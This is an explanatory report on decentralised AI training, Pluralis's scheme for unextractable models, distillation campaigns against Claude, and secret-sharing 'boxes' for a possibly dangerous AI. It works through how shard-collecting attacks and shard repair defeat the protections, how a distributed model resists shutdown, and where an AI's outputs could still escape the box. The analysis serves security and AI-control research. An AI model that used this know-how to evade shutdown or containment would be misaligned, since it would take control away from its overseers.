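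Long says that stopping the model would require all participants to withdraw within a short time, but a pipeline is slightly more fragile because it stops once any stage has no machines left. Suppose a model has seven stages, with 16 machines holding each. If half of all machines leave at random, the chance that some stage loses all 16 is about 1 in 9,400. If 90% leave, it is about 76%. Shutting the model down therefore requires an overwhelming majority of machines to leave or a deliberate attack on a single stage, and anyone with a saved copy of the missing stage can bring the model back.

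Outsiders could also sabotage the training by joining the network and sending false corrections. Whether this works depends on how the network checks its members' work. The network might require a deposit from each member, recalculate a sample of the results and confiscate the deposits of those who cheat. A government could then accept the lost deposits and keep sending false corrections until it had ruined the model. If members instead had to prove, with little extra computation and near certainty, that each calculation was correct, the network would reject the false corrections, and Long thinks the only remaining option might be to physically disrupt the communication lines. Better protection against fraud would make a dangerous run harder to stop. False corrections also cannot damage a model that has finished training.

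Pluralis could have stopped Pluralis-8B by shutting down the first or last stage, or by no longer renewing the credentials that the machines need to connect to one another. But the company's stated aim is a protocol that works without central direction, which would remove these controls.

Long still thinks that Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, because its training data and methods would be public, many owners would have to agree to changes, and developers would have less reason to race once cooperation produced the best models. Public data and methods would help outsiders look for hidden flaws. The other two advantages depend on the owners, who would profit from a more capable model and might vote for one, and several networks could race against one another. The argument also depends on participants being unable to combine their shards and leave with the whole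 model, and pipeline parallelism alone does not stop them from doing so.

### What inspectors would have to find

Plans to limit training compute usually rely on inspectors finding large data centres, but communication-efficient methods make it more practical to spread a training run over many smaller sites. A single company or state could do this more easily than Pluralis did. It could avoid most of the problems that strangers' home computers cause by buying identical chips, renting much faster lines between its buildings and keeping every machine running.

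An open network would be hard to dismantle but also hard to hide, because its organizers have to publish instructions for joining, which inspectors can also read. Pluralis showed live data from individual machines on its public dashboard. A private network doesn't need to advertise, so it is probably the greater worry for anyone enforcing a secret-proof agreement.

A limit on the size of each site would miss both kinds of network. Aguirre's proposed caps would apply wherever the machines are, because they count all the compute behind a model's output, but somebody would still have to add up that compute. An internet provider might recognise a network by its traffic pattern. Each contributor to Pluralis-8B, for example, exchanged about 180 megabytes with the averaging machines roughly every 17 minutes, on top of a steady flow of activations. An operator who wanted to hide could presumably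 spread out these bursts.

Controls built into chips could reach further, but they would have to cover consumer products. The RTX 4090 and 5090, both sold for gaming, made up 55% of the contributors' machines in Agora. All the graphics cards that Pluralis lists come from one manufacturer, Nvidia, so a government would not need to persuade many companies. The controls would not apply to cards that people already own.

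Barnett argues for restricting research into more efficient training, which reduces the number of chips a developer needs. The same argument applies to research into better compression, which reduces the number that have to be in one place. A treaty that limited only the first kind of research would leave a way around its inspections. But communication-efficient training also helps ordinary companies use chips in several datacentres and helps universities train models they could not otherwise afford, so a ban would affect many people with no interest in evading a treaty. It would also come too late to suppress the basic methods, since companies and universities have published them and anyone can download Agora's code.

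## Can a shared model be kept from ever being assembled by one party?

Pipeline parallelism gives each participant only one shard of the model, but a patient participant can collect the others by repeatedly leaving the network and rejoining under a new name until they have a copy of every shard. This is a kind of *Sybil attack*, in which one person poses as many. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes repeatedly changing the shards so that copies taken at different times don't fit together.

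The whole team works at Pluralis, the company that trained Pluralis-8B, and the company ran the tests of the method itself. Long and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, so outside reviewers have read it, but reviewers don't normally try to break a system themselves.

### Shards that fit only their own moment

Suppose Ana and Ben share a model that multiplies its input by 6. Ana multiplies the input by 2, and Ben multiplies her result by 3. Ana picks a random number, 5, multiplies her parameter by it and tells Ben to divide his by it, so they now hold 10 and 0.6. An hour later they do the same with 4, which leaves them with 40 and 0.15. The product is still 6 after each change, so customers see no difference in the model's output.

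A thief who copied Ana's 10 after the first change and Ben's 0.15 after the second has a genuine copy of each shard, but the two multiply to 1.5. To correct the result, the thief would need the missing factor of 4, which Ana and Ben have both deleted.

With single numbers, the thief could find the missing factor by querying the real model once and comparing its answer with the 1.5. But in a language model, the missing factor at each boundary between stages is a grid of millions of numbers.

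### From numbers to matrices

For each token, a stage of Llama-3.2-1B would pass on a list of 2,048 numbers. Multiplying that list by a square grid of numbers, called a *matrix*, mixes it by replacing each number with a weighted sum of all of them. If the matrix is *invertible*, multiplying the result by another matrix, its inverse, recovers the original list.

In the simplest case, one stage ends by multiplying its activations by a matrix V, and the next stage begins by multiplying them by a matrix U. The first stage draws a random invertible matrix M and sends it to the second with its inverse, and the two stages make these replacements:

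V → V M  and  U → M⁻¹ U

The model's answers stay the same because V M M⁻¹ U = V U. Both stages then delete M. Long and colleagues call this a morphing step.

After many steps, V has been multiplied by a long product of random matrices and U by the inverse of that product. A thief who joins V from step 10 to U from step 50 lacks the product of the 40 matrices in between, which Long and colleagues call the *bridge matrix*. Participants see the newest matrix before they delete it, so a dishonest participant can bridge two consecutive steps. The network therefore makes newcomers wait two steps before they get a place.

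The random matrices are mostly *orthogonal*, meaning they rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. For example, a quarter turn changes (3, 4) into (−4, 3), and both have length 5. Preserving length keeps rounding errors small. The network also draws the matrices so that every rotation is equally likely, so a thief has no reason to guess one over another.

Transformers have two features that complicate the scheme. One is the *skip connection*, which adds a layer's input X to its output F(X). No parameters act on that second X, so nothing there can absorb the random matrices. Long and colleagues insert a matrix Q, which at first changes nothing:

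F(X) + X  becomes  F(X) + X Q, where Q → M_in⁻¹ Q M_out

M_in is the new random matrix at the entrance, and M_out is the one at the exit. Because Q depends on both, a copy of the stage has to match its neighbours on both sides.

The other complication is normalisation, which rescales each token's list to keep the numbers from growing too large. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the list by its root mean square and then multiplies each number by its own parameter. Once a random matrix has mixed the numbers, these parameters no longer match them, so Long and colleagues move the parameters into the next matrix, U. A random matrix that isn't a pure rotation also changes the root mean square, so the stage keeps an extra matrix that undoes the accumulated mixing for that calculation only. This extra matrix starts as a secret random rotation, which doesn't affect the root mean square but stops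 a thief from using the matrix to work out the accumulated mixing.

### The odds of collecting a full set

Long and colleagues estimate an attacker's chances from four quantities:

- p is the attacker's share of all the machines that want to take part.
- R is the number of replicas, the machines that hold the same stage in parallel.
- S is the number of stages.
- T is the number of morphing steps during which the attacker takes part.

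Without morphing, the attacker needs each stage once, at any time. The chance of getting a particular stage is roughly pRT, so the chance of getting all of them is about

(pRT)^S

With morphing, the attacker needs every stage within three consecutive steps, because the latest matrix can only bridge a copy to the step before or after it. The chance of getting one stage in such a window is about 3pR, and T steps contain T − 2 windows. The chance of success is therefore about

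(T − 2)(3pR)^S

Suppose an attacker has a thousandth of the machines (p = 0.001) in a system with ten replicas, seven stages and 100 steps. Without morphing, pRT is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1. With morphing, the probability is 98 × 0.03^7, or about 2 × 10^−9.

The first of these numbers is too high, because the approximation only works when pRT is small. The exact formula in the same paper gives 4%. But the exact values below, which assume one morphing step every 30 seconds, show that the attacker only has to wait.

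| Steps | No morphing | Morphing, no skip connections | Morphing, with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (50 minutes) | 4% | 3 × 10^−7 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 1,000 (8 hours) | over 99.9% | 4% | 2 × 10^−8 |
| 10,000 (3.5 days) | almost 100% | 99.9% | 2 × 10^−7 |

The middle column applies to networks without the matrix Q, where an attacker needs only two neighbouring stages at about the same time and can collect the other pairs on other days.

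The method depends heavily on the attacker controlling few of the machines. In Pluralis-8B, where 612 clients asked to join, a single client was already 0.16% of the applicants. With 1% of the machines, an attacker in the example above would have an 80% chance of success within a week. With 10%, the chance would be 74% in any window of three steps, so an honest majority is far from enough. Adding replicas also helps the attacker by creating more positions to occupy. Going from 10 replicas to 100 has about the same effect as giving the attacker ten times as many machines. Adding stages makes the attack much harder.

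These formulas assume that the network fills every place at random at every step. A lone attacker's real odds should be lower, because Long and colleagues would keep each machine in the stage it first got and give free places to whoever had waited longest. These measures would not stop seven participants, one in each stage, who agree to save their shards at the same moment. With ten replicas, that takes 7 of the 70 machines.

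The last column may also be too optimistic for a finished model. Suppose an attacker holds stages 1 and 2 together at step 10, and stages 2 and 3 together at step 50. If training is over, only the random matrices have changed stage 2 between those steps. Comparing the two copies of stage 2 should reveal the bridge matrices at both ends, much as comparing Ben's 0.6 and 0.15 reveals the missing 4, and the attacker could join all three stages. The odds for an attacker who keeps every copy would then be closer to those in the middle column. This attack is inferred from the algebra and has not been tested, and it would be less exact during training, when the parameters also change.

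### What the changes cost

Long and colleagues tested whether this mixing damages a model by applying 10,000 morphing steps to two open models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. At 16-bit precisions, which save memory, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable. They fixed this by keeping a high-precision copy on disk, applying each new matrix to that copy and loading a rounded version for use, which made the drift negligible at every precision.

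For Llama-3.2-1B with a morphing step every 30 seconds, the method made answers about 3% slower, used about 10% more graphics card memory and added 0.1% to network traffic. Few security measures for AI models add so little overhead. But the team simulated the whole network on one machine, so delays on a real network could differ, and it did not test attacks that exploit leaked information such as how long calculations take.

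The method also works during training, at least on a small scale. Long and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens, and with orthogonal matrices the final loss was within 0.01 of ordinary training. A morphing step after every 100 training steps added 1.6% to the training time. Training became unstable with matrices that also strongly stretched the numbers. The method doesn't work with the standard AdamW rule, so the team used Muon instead. AdamW stores the squares of past corrections, which lack the original plus and minus signs, so a stage cannot convert them when its parameters change.

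### Repairing shards that don't match

A thief with mismatched shards can try to calculate the bridge matrix from the activations. If the same text passes through a boundary at two times, the later activations equal the earlier ones multiplied by the bridge matrix. With enough varied text, this equation has only one solution. Long and colleagues concede that this attack would make the model almost free to steal.

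They consider the attack impractical because the network sends texts along random routes. An attacker who also held an earlier stage could force a match by sending the same false activations both times, but these would differ from those the other replicas produce. Comparing replicas might not catch a paying customer who sends the same long prompts on two days, since those activations would be genuine. The customer's own machines would still have to be on the route both times and recognise the prompts among other traffic.

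The remaining option is to retrain the mismatched model until its parts work together again. Long and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.2-1B, with a mismatch between every pair of neighbouring layers. The model began with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random parameters. Reducing it to 20 took at least 60% of the tokens that training from scratch would have taken, and reducing it to 17 took about 80%.

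How much a 40% saving helps a thief depends on the thief's budget. If the original training run cost $100 million, the repair would still cost at least $60 million, which a group with $10 million cannot afford. Long and colleagues have this kind of attacker in mind, and they think most could not afford a repair even at 10% of the original cost. A rival company that could pay the full $100 million would save up to $40 million, but it could have trained such a model anyway, because the scheme allows the code and training data to be public.

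The barrier also weakens over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, training from scratch takes 40% less compute after about five and a half months. If they cut it tenfold a year, the same reduction takes less than three months. The compute needed to overcome a barrier set at 60% of training compute falls at the same rate.

The 60% figure is also only for the best repair the team tried, and somebody may find a more efficient one. A mismatch at every layer is the worst case for the thief, but Pluralis-8B had 32 layers and only six boundaries between stages. A model with fewer mismatches is probably easier to repair. A thief might also search for the bridge matrices alone. An orthogonal matrix of width 2,048 has about 2.1 million free values, so the thief would have far fewer numbers to find than in the whole billion-parameter model.

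### A lock that protects income

Pluralis wants unextractable models so that the people who train them can earn money. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) argues that nobody will pay contributors for a model that anyone can copy. Under Protocol Learning, Long's plan for part ownership, contributors would hold their shares as credentials. A customer spends a credential to use the model, and the network then issues a new one to the contributors, who can sell it. The plan only works if the model cannot run anywhere else. Long notes that a thief could run a stolen copy on one efficient cluster and undercut the network's prices.

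The stated goal is to build some of the largest models ever trained. Unextractable models limit copying but not capability, and they would help advance AI if the income attracted more machines.

Their effect on control is mixed. Long and colleagues warn that nobody could inspect the parameters or disable such a model, which could help people host harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest having a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use. But morphing could make the network easier to shut down permanently. If every machine in one stage disappeared, an old copy of that stage would no longer fit its neighbours, so the other machines could revive the model only if they had saved their own shards when that copy was made.

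### Copying the answers instead

None of this prevents distillation, in which someone trains another model on this one's outputs, because that requires only the ordinary queries any customer can send. A thief could also retrain mismatched shards on the model's own answers. This might take fewer tokens than retraining on web text, but Long and colleagues did not test it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public account of large-scale distillation. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges.

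| Developer | Exchanges | What the queries sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. This produced training text for a reasoning model. MiniMax was still collecting Claude's outputs when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours it had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. The developers reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' queries with those of unrelated customers.

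Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and traces of the infrastructure they used. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. Anthropic competes with all three developers and uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, and none of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

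Anthropic also doesn't measure how much the developers gained. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, or 3% of the text used to train Pluralis-8B. Distillation on this scale cannot replace a developer's own training, but it can supply worked examples of the skills that are hardest to learn from web pages.

### How long the leaders stay ahead

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long secrecy protects a lead. Epoch AI measures this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points.

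The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot easily tune their models for. It suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, in which case a lag measured at four months would be closer to eight.

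Some followers have much less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores 148 in Epoch AI's data, close to GPT-5's 150. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI marks as speculative.

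This is consistent with distillation helping, but better methods, published research and skilled staff could also explain it. ChinaTalk roughly estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without learning from the leaders, but that estimate covers all of these routes.

The lag can also shrink suddenly. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks don't necessarily measure the cyber capabilities Amodei meant, so the release doesn't disprove his estimate.

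The developers of all the closed models in these comparisons already kept the parameters secret, so making a model unextractable would probably not give it a much longer lead. An unextractable model might even be easier to imitate. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing traffic across accounts, and it responded by tightening identity checks and sharing what it knew with other developers. A network that has no central operator and sells access through credentials anyone can resell would have trouble detecting such campaigns or responding in these ways.

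## Can secret sharing make an AI run only when its keepers agree?

In Pluralis's scheme, every participant holds real parameters, and the protection comes from how quickly those parameters go out of date. *Secret sharing* instead splits each parameter into several numbers that look random to the keepers who hold them. With *secure multi-party computation* (MPC), the keepers can run the model together without any of them seeing any parameter, but this makes a large language model thousands of times slower. The method also cannot stop the keepers from colluding. In the best-known scheme, a bare majority can always recover the model and run it without the others.

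### Hiding a number in a line

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published that scheme in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

This example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which works like a clock with 17 hours. After 16 comes 0, so 20 becomes 3. (Real systems use a much larger modulus.) Suppose a model has a weight of 5. Its owner picks a random slope, say 2, and calculates the line 5 + 2t at t = 1, 2 and 3. Ana gets 7, Ben gets 9, and a third keeper, Carla, gets 11. The weight is the line's value at t = 0, which nobody receives.

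Any two keepers can work out the weight. The line rises by 2 from Ana's point to Ben's, so one step back from Ana's 7 gives the weight, 5. But Ana alone learns nothing about the weight. Her 7 would also fit a weight of 0 with a slope of 7, or a weight of 10 with a slope of 14. Each of the 17 possible weights fits her share with exactly one slope, and all the slopes are equally likely. More computing power would not help her, whereas a fast enough computer could break most ordinary encryption.

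Secret sharing takes the least computation when the whole model is encrypted conventionally and only the key is shared. However, once two keepers pool their shares of the key, the machine that decrypts the model has a complete copy. To avoid that, the keepers have to hold shares of the model itself and compute with those shares without combining them.

### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

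Suppose a customer wants to multiply the weight by an input of 3. The customer hides the 3 in the line 3 + 4t and sends the keepers 7, 11 and 15.

Adding the two hidden numbers would be easy because the keepers wouldn't need to exchange any messages. Each keeper adds their own two shares, which gives 14, 3 and 9. These are points on the line 8 + 6t, whose value at t = 0 is the sum, 8.

To multiply, each keeper multiplies their own two shares instead. Ana gets 49, Ben 99 and Carla 165, or 15, 14 and 12 modulo 17. These are points on

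(5 + 2t)(3 + 4t) = 15 + 26t + 8t²

and the value at t = 0 is 15, the right answer. Because of the t² term, this is a curve instead of a line, and it takes three points to determine it. The formula for going back to t = 0 is three times the first point, minus three times the second, plus the third: 45 − 42 + 12 = 15.

A second multiplication would add a t³ term, so the keepers would need a fourth point, which nobody has. So after each multiplication, they have to turn their results back into points on a line. Each keeper hides their product in a new random line and sends each of the others one point on it. If Ana uses 15 + t, Ben 14 + 5t and Carla 12 + 3t, Ana gets the points 16, 2 and 15. She combines them with the same formula, 48 − 6 + 15 = 57, which is 6 modulo 17. Ben and Carla do the same with their points.

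| | Ana (t = 1) | Ben (t = 2) | Carla (t = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the weight, 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Shares of the input, 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Products of the shares | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| New shares of the answer, 15 | 6 | 14 | 5 |

The last row lies on the line 15 + 8t, so any two keepers can again recover the answer, and all three can continue the calculation. The exchange of messages is called a *round*. Independent multiplications can share a round, but a multiplication that uses the result of another must wait for that one to finish.

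### How many keepers have to collude

In this example, multiplying takes all three keepers but recovering the weight takes only two. Carla can therefore stop the joint calculation by refusing to take part, but she cannot stop Ana and Ben from pooling their shares of every parameter and running the model on their own computer.

Adding keepers can raise the number who must collude to take the model, but never above a bare majority of the group. If it takes k keepers to recover a number, it takes 2k − 1 to multiply in this way. With seven keepers, k can be at most 4, so any four can take the model. If the group sets k at 3, it can keep working with two members offline, but any three can take the model.

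Suppose each keeper has an independent 10% chance of being willing to collude. The chance that a group has enough colluders to run the AI is 2.8% with three keepers and k set at 2, and 0.27% with seven keepers and k set at 4. Real keepers are unlikely to be independent, because the same government can pressure several of them, or the same software flaw can let an intruder into all their machines. Colluders also leave no trace in the protocol, so the honest keepers may never find out.

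The keepers can at least protect themselves against a thief who breaks into their machines one at a time. They occasionally add a random line that passes through 0 at t = 0, such as 6t, which changes their shares of the weight from 7, 9 and 11 to 13, 4 and 12. The weight is still 5, but combining Ana's old 7 with Ben's new 4 gives the wrong value, 10. Pluralis's morphing uses the same idea.

Other schemes give each keeper a real veto. In *additive* sharing, the owner might split the weight 5 into 12 and 10, which add up to 22, or 5 modulo 17, and recovering it takes both. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the standard way to multiply such shares, with help from a dealer. The dealer picks two random numbers, say 4 and 9, and gives the two keepers shares of both and of their product, 36 (2 modulo 17). The keepers then reveal the differences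 5 − 4 = 1 and 3 − 9 = 11. Without the dealer's numbers these are useless to an outsider, but the keepers can use them to calculate their shares of the answer:

2 + 1 × 9 + 11 × 4 + 1 × 11 = 66, or 15 modulo 17

This design also requires trusting the dealer, who knows the 4 and can recover the weight by colluding with either keeper to learn the 1. More elaborate cryptography can replace the dealer, but it takes more computation.

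### A box for a dangerous AI

The same secrecy might protect the world from an AI. Christiano's cryptographic box relied on homomorphic encryption, which lets one computer calculate with data it cannot read. A later forum post proposes MPC instead. Three hosts would hold shares of a possibly dangerous program, run it using a public set of rules, and send back shares of the result. Only the program's owner would combine those shares.

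The argument for safety is that the program cannot affect any single host, because each host handles numbers that are random whatever the program is. If the program could crash a host's computer, the crash would reveal something about the program, which the secrecy proof rules out. Unlike the security of homomorphic encryption, this proof doesn't depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, so it holds however clever the AI is. The scheme needs at least three hosts because two cannot multiply hidden bits with the same perfect secrecy.

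The author tested the idea on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours and can in principle carry out any computation. One large pattern took about a second per step, three times as long as without the protection. On a simpler grid whose rule needs only addition, the program ran about 133,000 steps a second, compared with about 4,000 for a rule that also needs multiplication. All three hosts' shares were in separate lists on the same computer, so the timings exclude any delay from sending messages between hosts.

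The proof covers each host only on its own, and it assumes that all the hosts follow the protocol. Any two hosts working together can recover the program and run it without a box. Electrical or radio signals could also leak from one machine to another. The author therefore recommends placing the machines at least a kilometre apart, in secure facilities connected by a single cable.

The proof also does not cover the output, which somebody has to read for the AI to be worth running. A persuasive text can still mislead its reader, and software can still do damage once somebody installs it. The problem is worse for an agent that searches the web and runs commands, because each of those actions is an output. The owner could accept only answers that are short and easy to check, such as a formal proof, but would lose most of the AI's uses.

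Secrecy also makes the hosts' consent less meaningful, since they don't know what they are running. If Ana, Ben and Carla hold a language model in shares and the customer's prompt is also split into shares, they can refuse to serve that customer but cannot recognise a dangerous request. They could run a filter on the shares and reveal only whether the prompt passes, but this would add another slow calculation to each request.

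### Minutes per token

The threefold slowdown does not carry over to language models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems that run transformers with cryptographic protection, based on what their developers had published. Apart from a mixture of experts, the largest model that any of them ran in full under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024. Most tests use models no larger than BERT, a family of language models from 2018, according to *From Models to Services* (2026).

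The table lists four MPC systems, newest first. The first row comes from *FuseFSS* (2026) and the others from the audit by Das and colleagues.

| System | Parameters | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS (2026) | 0.34 billion | 3.0 seconds for a text of 128 tokens | 2.4 GB, plus 37 GB of keys |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | 832 seconds per token | 5.6 GB per token |
| SIGMA (2024) | 7 to 13 billion | 23 to 38 seconds per token | 12 to 19 GB per token, plus 255 to 419 GB of keys |
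| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | 164 seconds per token | 2.1 GB per token |

The figures in these rows were measured in different ways, so they don't rank the systems. The FuseFSS figures are for a BERT model, which reads a text in one pass and doesn't write anything. SIGMA's times exclude preparing and delivering the keys, which are random data that a dealer supplies in advance. BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors and SIGMA on graphics cards. Das and colleagues found only one pair of systems, out of 1,891 possible pairs, whose published results were directly comparable. Figures can differ even for a single system. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives BumbleBee's time as about 8 minutes per token rather than almost 14.

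*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, comes closest to a model with several keepers. Its system splits both the parameters of LLaMA-7B and the customer's prompt among three computing parties. With a prompt of eight tokens, the first new token took 200 seconds and the second another 164. The model produced exactly the same tokens as it did without protection. The system keeps the parameters and the prompt secret from any single party that follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, but any two parties together hold enough to recover the model.

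Most other systems don't divide the parameters among keepers. In the common arrangement, which *SecMoE* (2026) also uses, the customer holds the prompt and a single server run by the company holds all the parameters. This hides the prompt from the company and the parameters from the customer, but the company can still run the model without anyone else's agreement.

Das and colleagues also estimated how these methods would perform on a model with 70 billion parameters. Without protection, a modern machine runs such a model in tens of milliseconds per token. SIGMA would take about 115 seconds per token, PUMA 27 minutes and BumbleBee 2.3 hours. A 500-token answer would take 16 hours with SIGMA, nine days with PUMA and 48 days with BumbleBee. SIGMA's keys would total about 1.4 terabytes, which would take 20 minutes to send even over a fast local network.

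Using independent keepers makes this worse. PUMA's three servers were all in Alibaba's cloud, where a message and its reply took a tenth of a millisecond. That is fine for a speed test, but the keepers of a dangerous model should not all rent machines from the same company. The same exchange between Europe and America would take hundreds of times longer. With connections of 100 megabits per second, sending the data alone would take between 24 and 77 minutes per token for the 70-billion-parameter model.

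The slowness restrains the AI somewhat, much as Bostrom's slow hardware would. At 115 seconds per token, a million tokens of reasoning would take more than three and a half years. But this limit disappears once enough keepers recover the parameters and run the model normally.

### Why the small steps cost the most

In ordinary use, a transformer spends most of its time multiplying large matrices and very little on the *non-linear* functions between those multiplications, but under MPC the non-linear functions take most of the time. A matrix multiplication consists entirely of sums and products, and the keepers can compute all the products in one round of messages. If the parameters were public, they would need no messages, because multiplying a share by a known number is as easy as adding, but hiding the parameters makes the messages necessary.

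The functions in between depend on things such as whether a number is negative, which a share does not reveal. The keepers have to break the hidden number into hidden bits and compare those over several rounds. They also have to calculate the result for every possible case, because knowing which case applied would tell them something about the number.

One of these functions, GELU, turns very negative numbers into roughly 0 and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Dong and colleagues replaced it with four pieces: 0 below −4, the number itself above 3, and two polynomials in between. For each value, the three parties make three hidden comparisons and calculate both polynomials. They multiply each piece by a hidden 1 or 0, so only the right piece counts. The result differs from GELU by at most about 0.014.

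Softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into proportions that add up to 1, takes even more steps. The parties find the largest score, calculate an exponential for each score and divide each exponential by their total. PUMA approximates the exponential of x as (1 + x/32)^32, which takes five squarings in a row. Even looking up a token is hard, because the parties must compare it with every entry in the vocabulary so that none of them learns which one the customer used.

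A trusted device can avoid this overhead by doing the non-linear steps on unmasked data. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) used one to run a 72-billion-parameter model. The trusted device adds a random mask to its data, an untrusted chip does the large multiplications, and the device then removes the mask's effect from the result. The device spent 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the masks. Maverick works with public parameters. A rival system, MOSAIC, also hides the parameters from the untrusted chips, but it still needs a trusted graphics card.

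Running the whole model on trusted hardware is also fast, with an overhead of less than 7% in the benchmarks that *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites. But anyone who can break into or control the hardware can use the model without the keepers' agreement. MPC has a high overhead because it works without any machine that everyone has to trust.

### Keepers who cheat, and training

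Of the 62 systems in the audit, 55 are secure only if everyone follows the protocol, and four protect against participants who break it. In the earlier example, if Carla reported 13 instead of 12, the product would come out as 16. Ana and Ben would not notice, because any three points fit some curve of that kind. A dishonest keeper could therefore change a shared model's answers without being caught.

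Checks against this kind of cheating exist, but in *PrivaDE*, Wong, Torkamani and colleagues (2026) describe the overhead as very high. Their two-party system judges how useful a dataset would be for training a model. To make it practical, they replaced the model with a smaller distilled one and revealed its middle section to the other party. Even with these changes, it took up to 15 minutes for models with only millions of parameters. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) uses a version of Shamir's scheme that packs several secrets into one polynomial, but leaves protection against cheating for future work.

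Researchers have also trained neural networks under MPC, with systems such as SecureNN and CryptGPU. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) cites both and examines participants who secretly break the rules during such training. Nobody appears to have trained a large language model from scratch this way. Das and colleagues estimate that protection makes running a 70-billion-parameter model between a thousand and a hundred thousand times more expensive. If training slowed down a thousandfold, the low end of that range, a 100-day run would take 274 years.

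In practice, a developer would therefore train the model normally and split it afterwards. The keepers would have to trust the developer to delete every complete copy, including those saved during training, and they could not verify the deletion from their shares.

### Sharing only the part that decides what to do next

If MPC is too slow for a whole AI, the designers could use it for a small part that the rest depends on. Ben Goertzel calls his version of this idea "cryptographic laterality" in a 2026 blog post, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*. He heads SingularityNET, which is building an open, decentralised AI system called Hyperon and a blockchain to run it on. The post answers an objection to his plan, that somebody could copy part of an open network, remove its good intentions and train in bad ones.

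Hyperon reasons partly by formal logic. At each step, a logic engine can draw a huge number of valid conclusions, most of them useless, so it needs a controller to choose which one to pursue. Goertzel considers this choice the hardest part of making logical AI work at scale. The controller has to learn from experience. The system reasons slowly at first, records which choices proved useful, and uses the patterns it finds to choose better next time. Goertzel expects patterns from different fields, such as biology and finance, to combine into general strategies that a copy trained on a single field would not have.

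He would therefore split this controller and the sensitive records behind it into shares across many machines. To choose each step, a group of machines would run the controller under MPC and reveal only a narrow instruction, such as to request a certain premise, merge two conclusions or refuse the task. Public knowledge and routine reasoning would stay outside the cryptography and run at normal speed. No machine would ever hold the complete controller, so nobody could steal it from one place.

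The group whose agreement the system needs, its *quorum*, would depend on the task. A simple, harmless question might need no quorum. A task that draws on biology, chemistry, security and ethics might need a minimum number of reputable machines from each of those fields, plus independent validators and a group responsible for governance. Goertzel wants the machines that must approve a line of reasoning to be the ones whose knowledge it requires. It isn't enough for many machines to appear in the record if the conclusion depended on only one.

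The aim can be written as

Fork < θ < Cap

where Cap is the ability of the whole network and θ is the level at which a separate system could contribute to a catastrophe. Fork is the most capable system that an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could extract or reconstruct. The whole network may thus be dangerously capable as long as every copy stays below the line. The proposal limits copying and use, and it puts a ceiling only on what thieves can build. Goertzel argues that this safety need not cost much ability, because there are many good ways to control reasoning and the designers can choose one that is hard to steal.

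That argument works only if one of the nearly best methods is hard to steal, and nobody has measured how hard it is. A thief would still have the public code and knowledge, and could train a new controller by the same slow process or let an ordinary language model choose the steps. If either worked well, Fork would rise above θ without anyone breaking the cryptography. The designers would have to test these substitutes repeatedly, since language models keep improving.

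The controller would also have to be very small. If it were a neural network the size of the one in the FuseFSS test, each decision would take about three seconds under the same conditions, and a line of reasoning with 1,000 decisions would take 50 minutes. Machines scattered around the world would take longer. Requiring many specialised machines for each decision makes a copy less useful, but the network may also stall when a few of them go offline.

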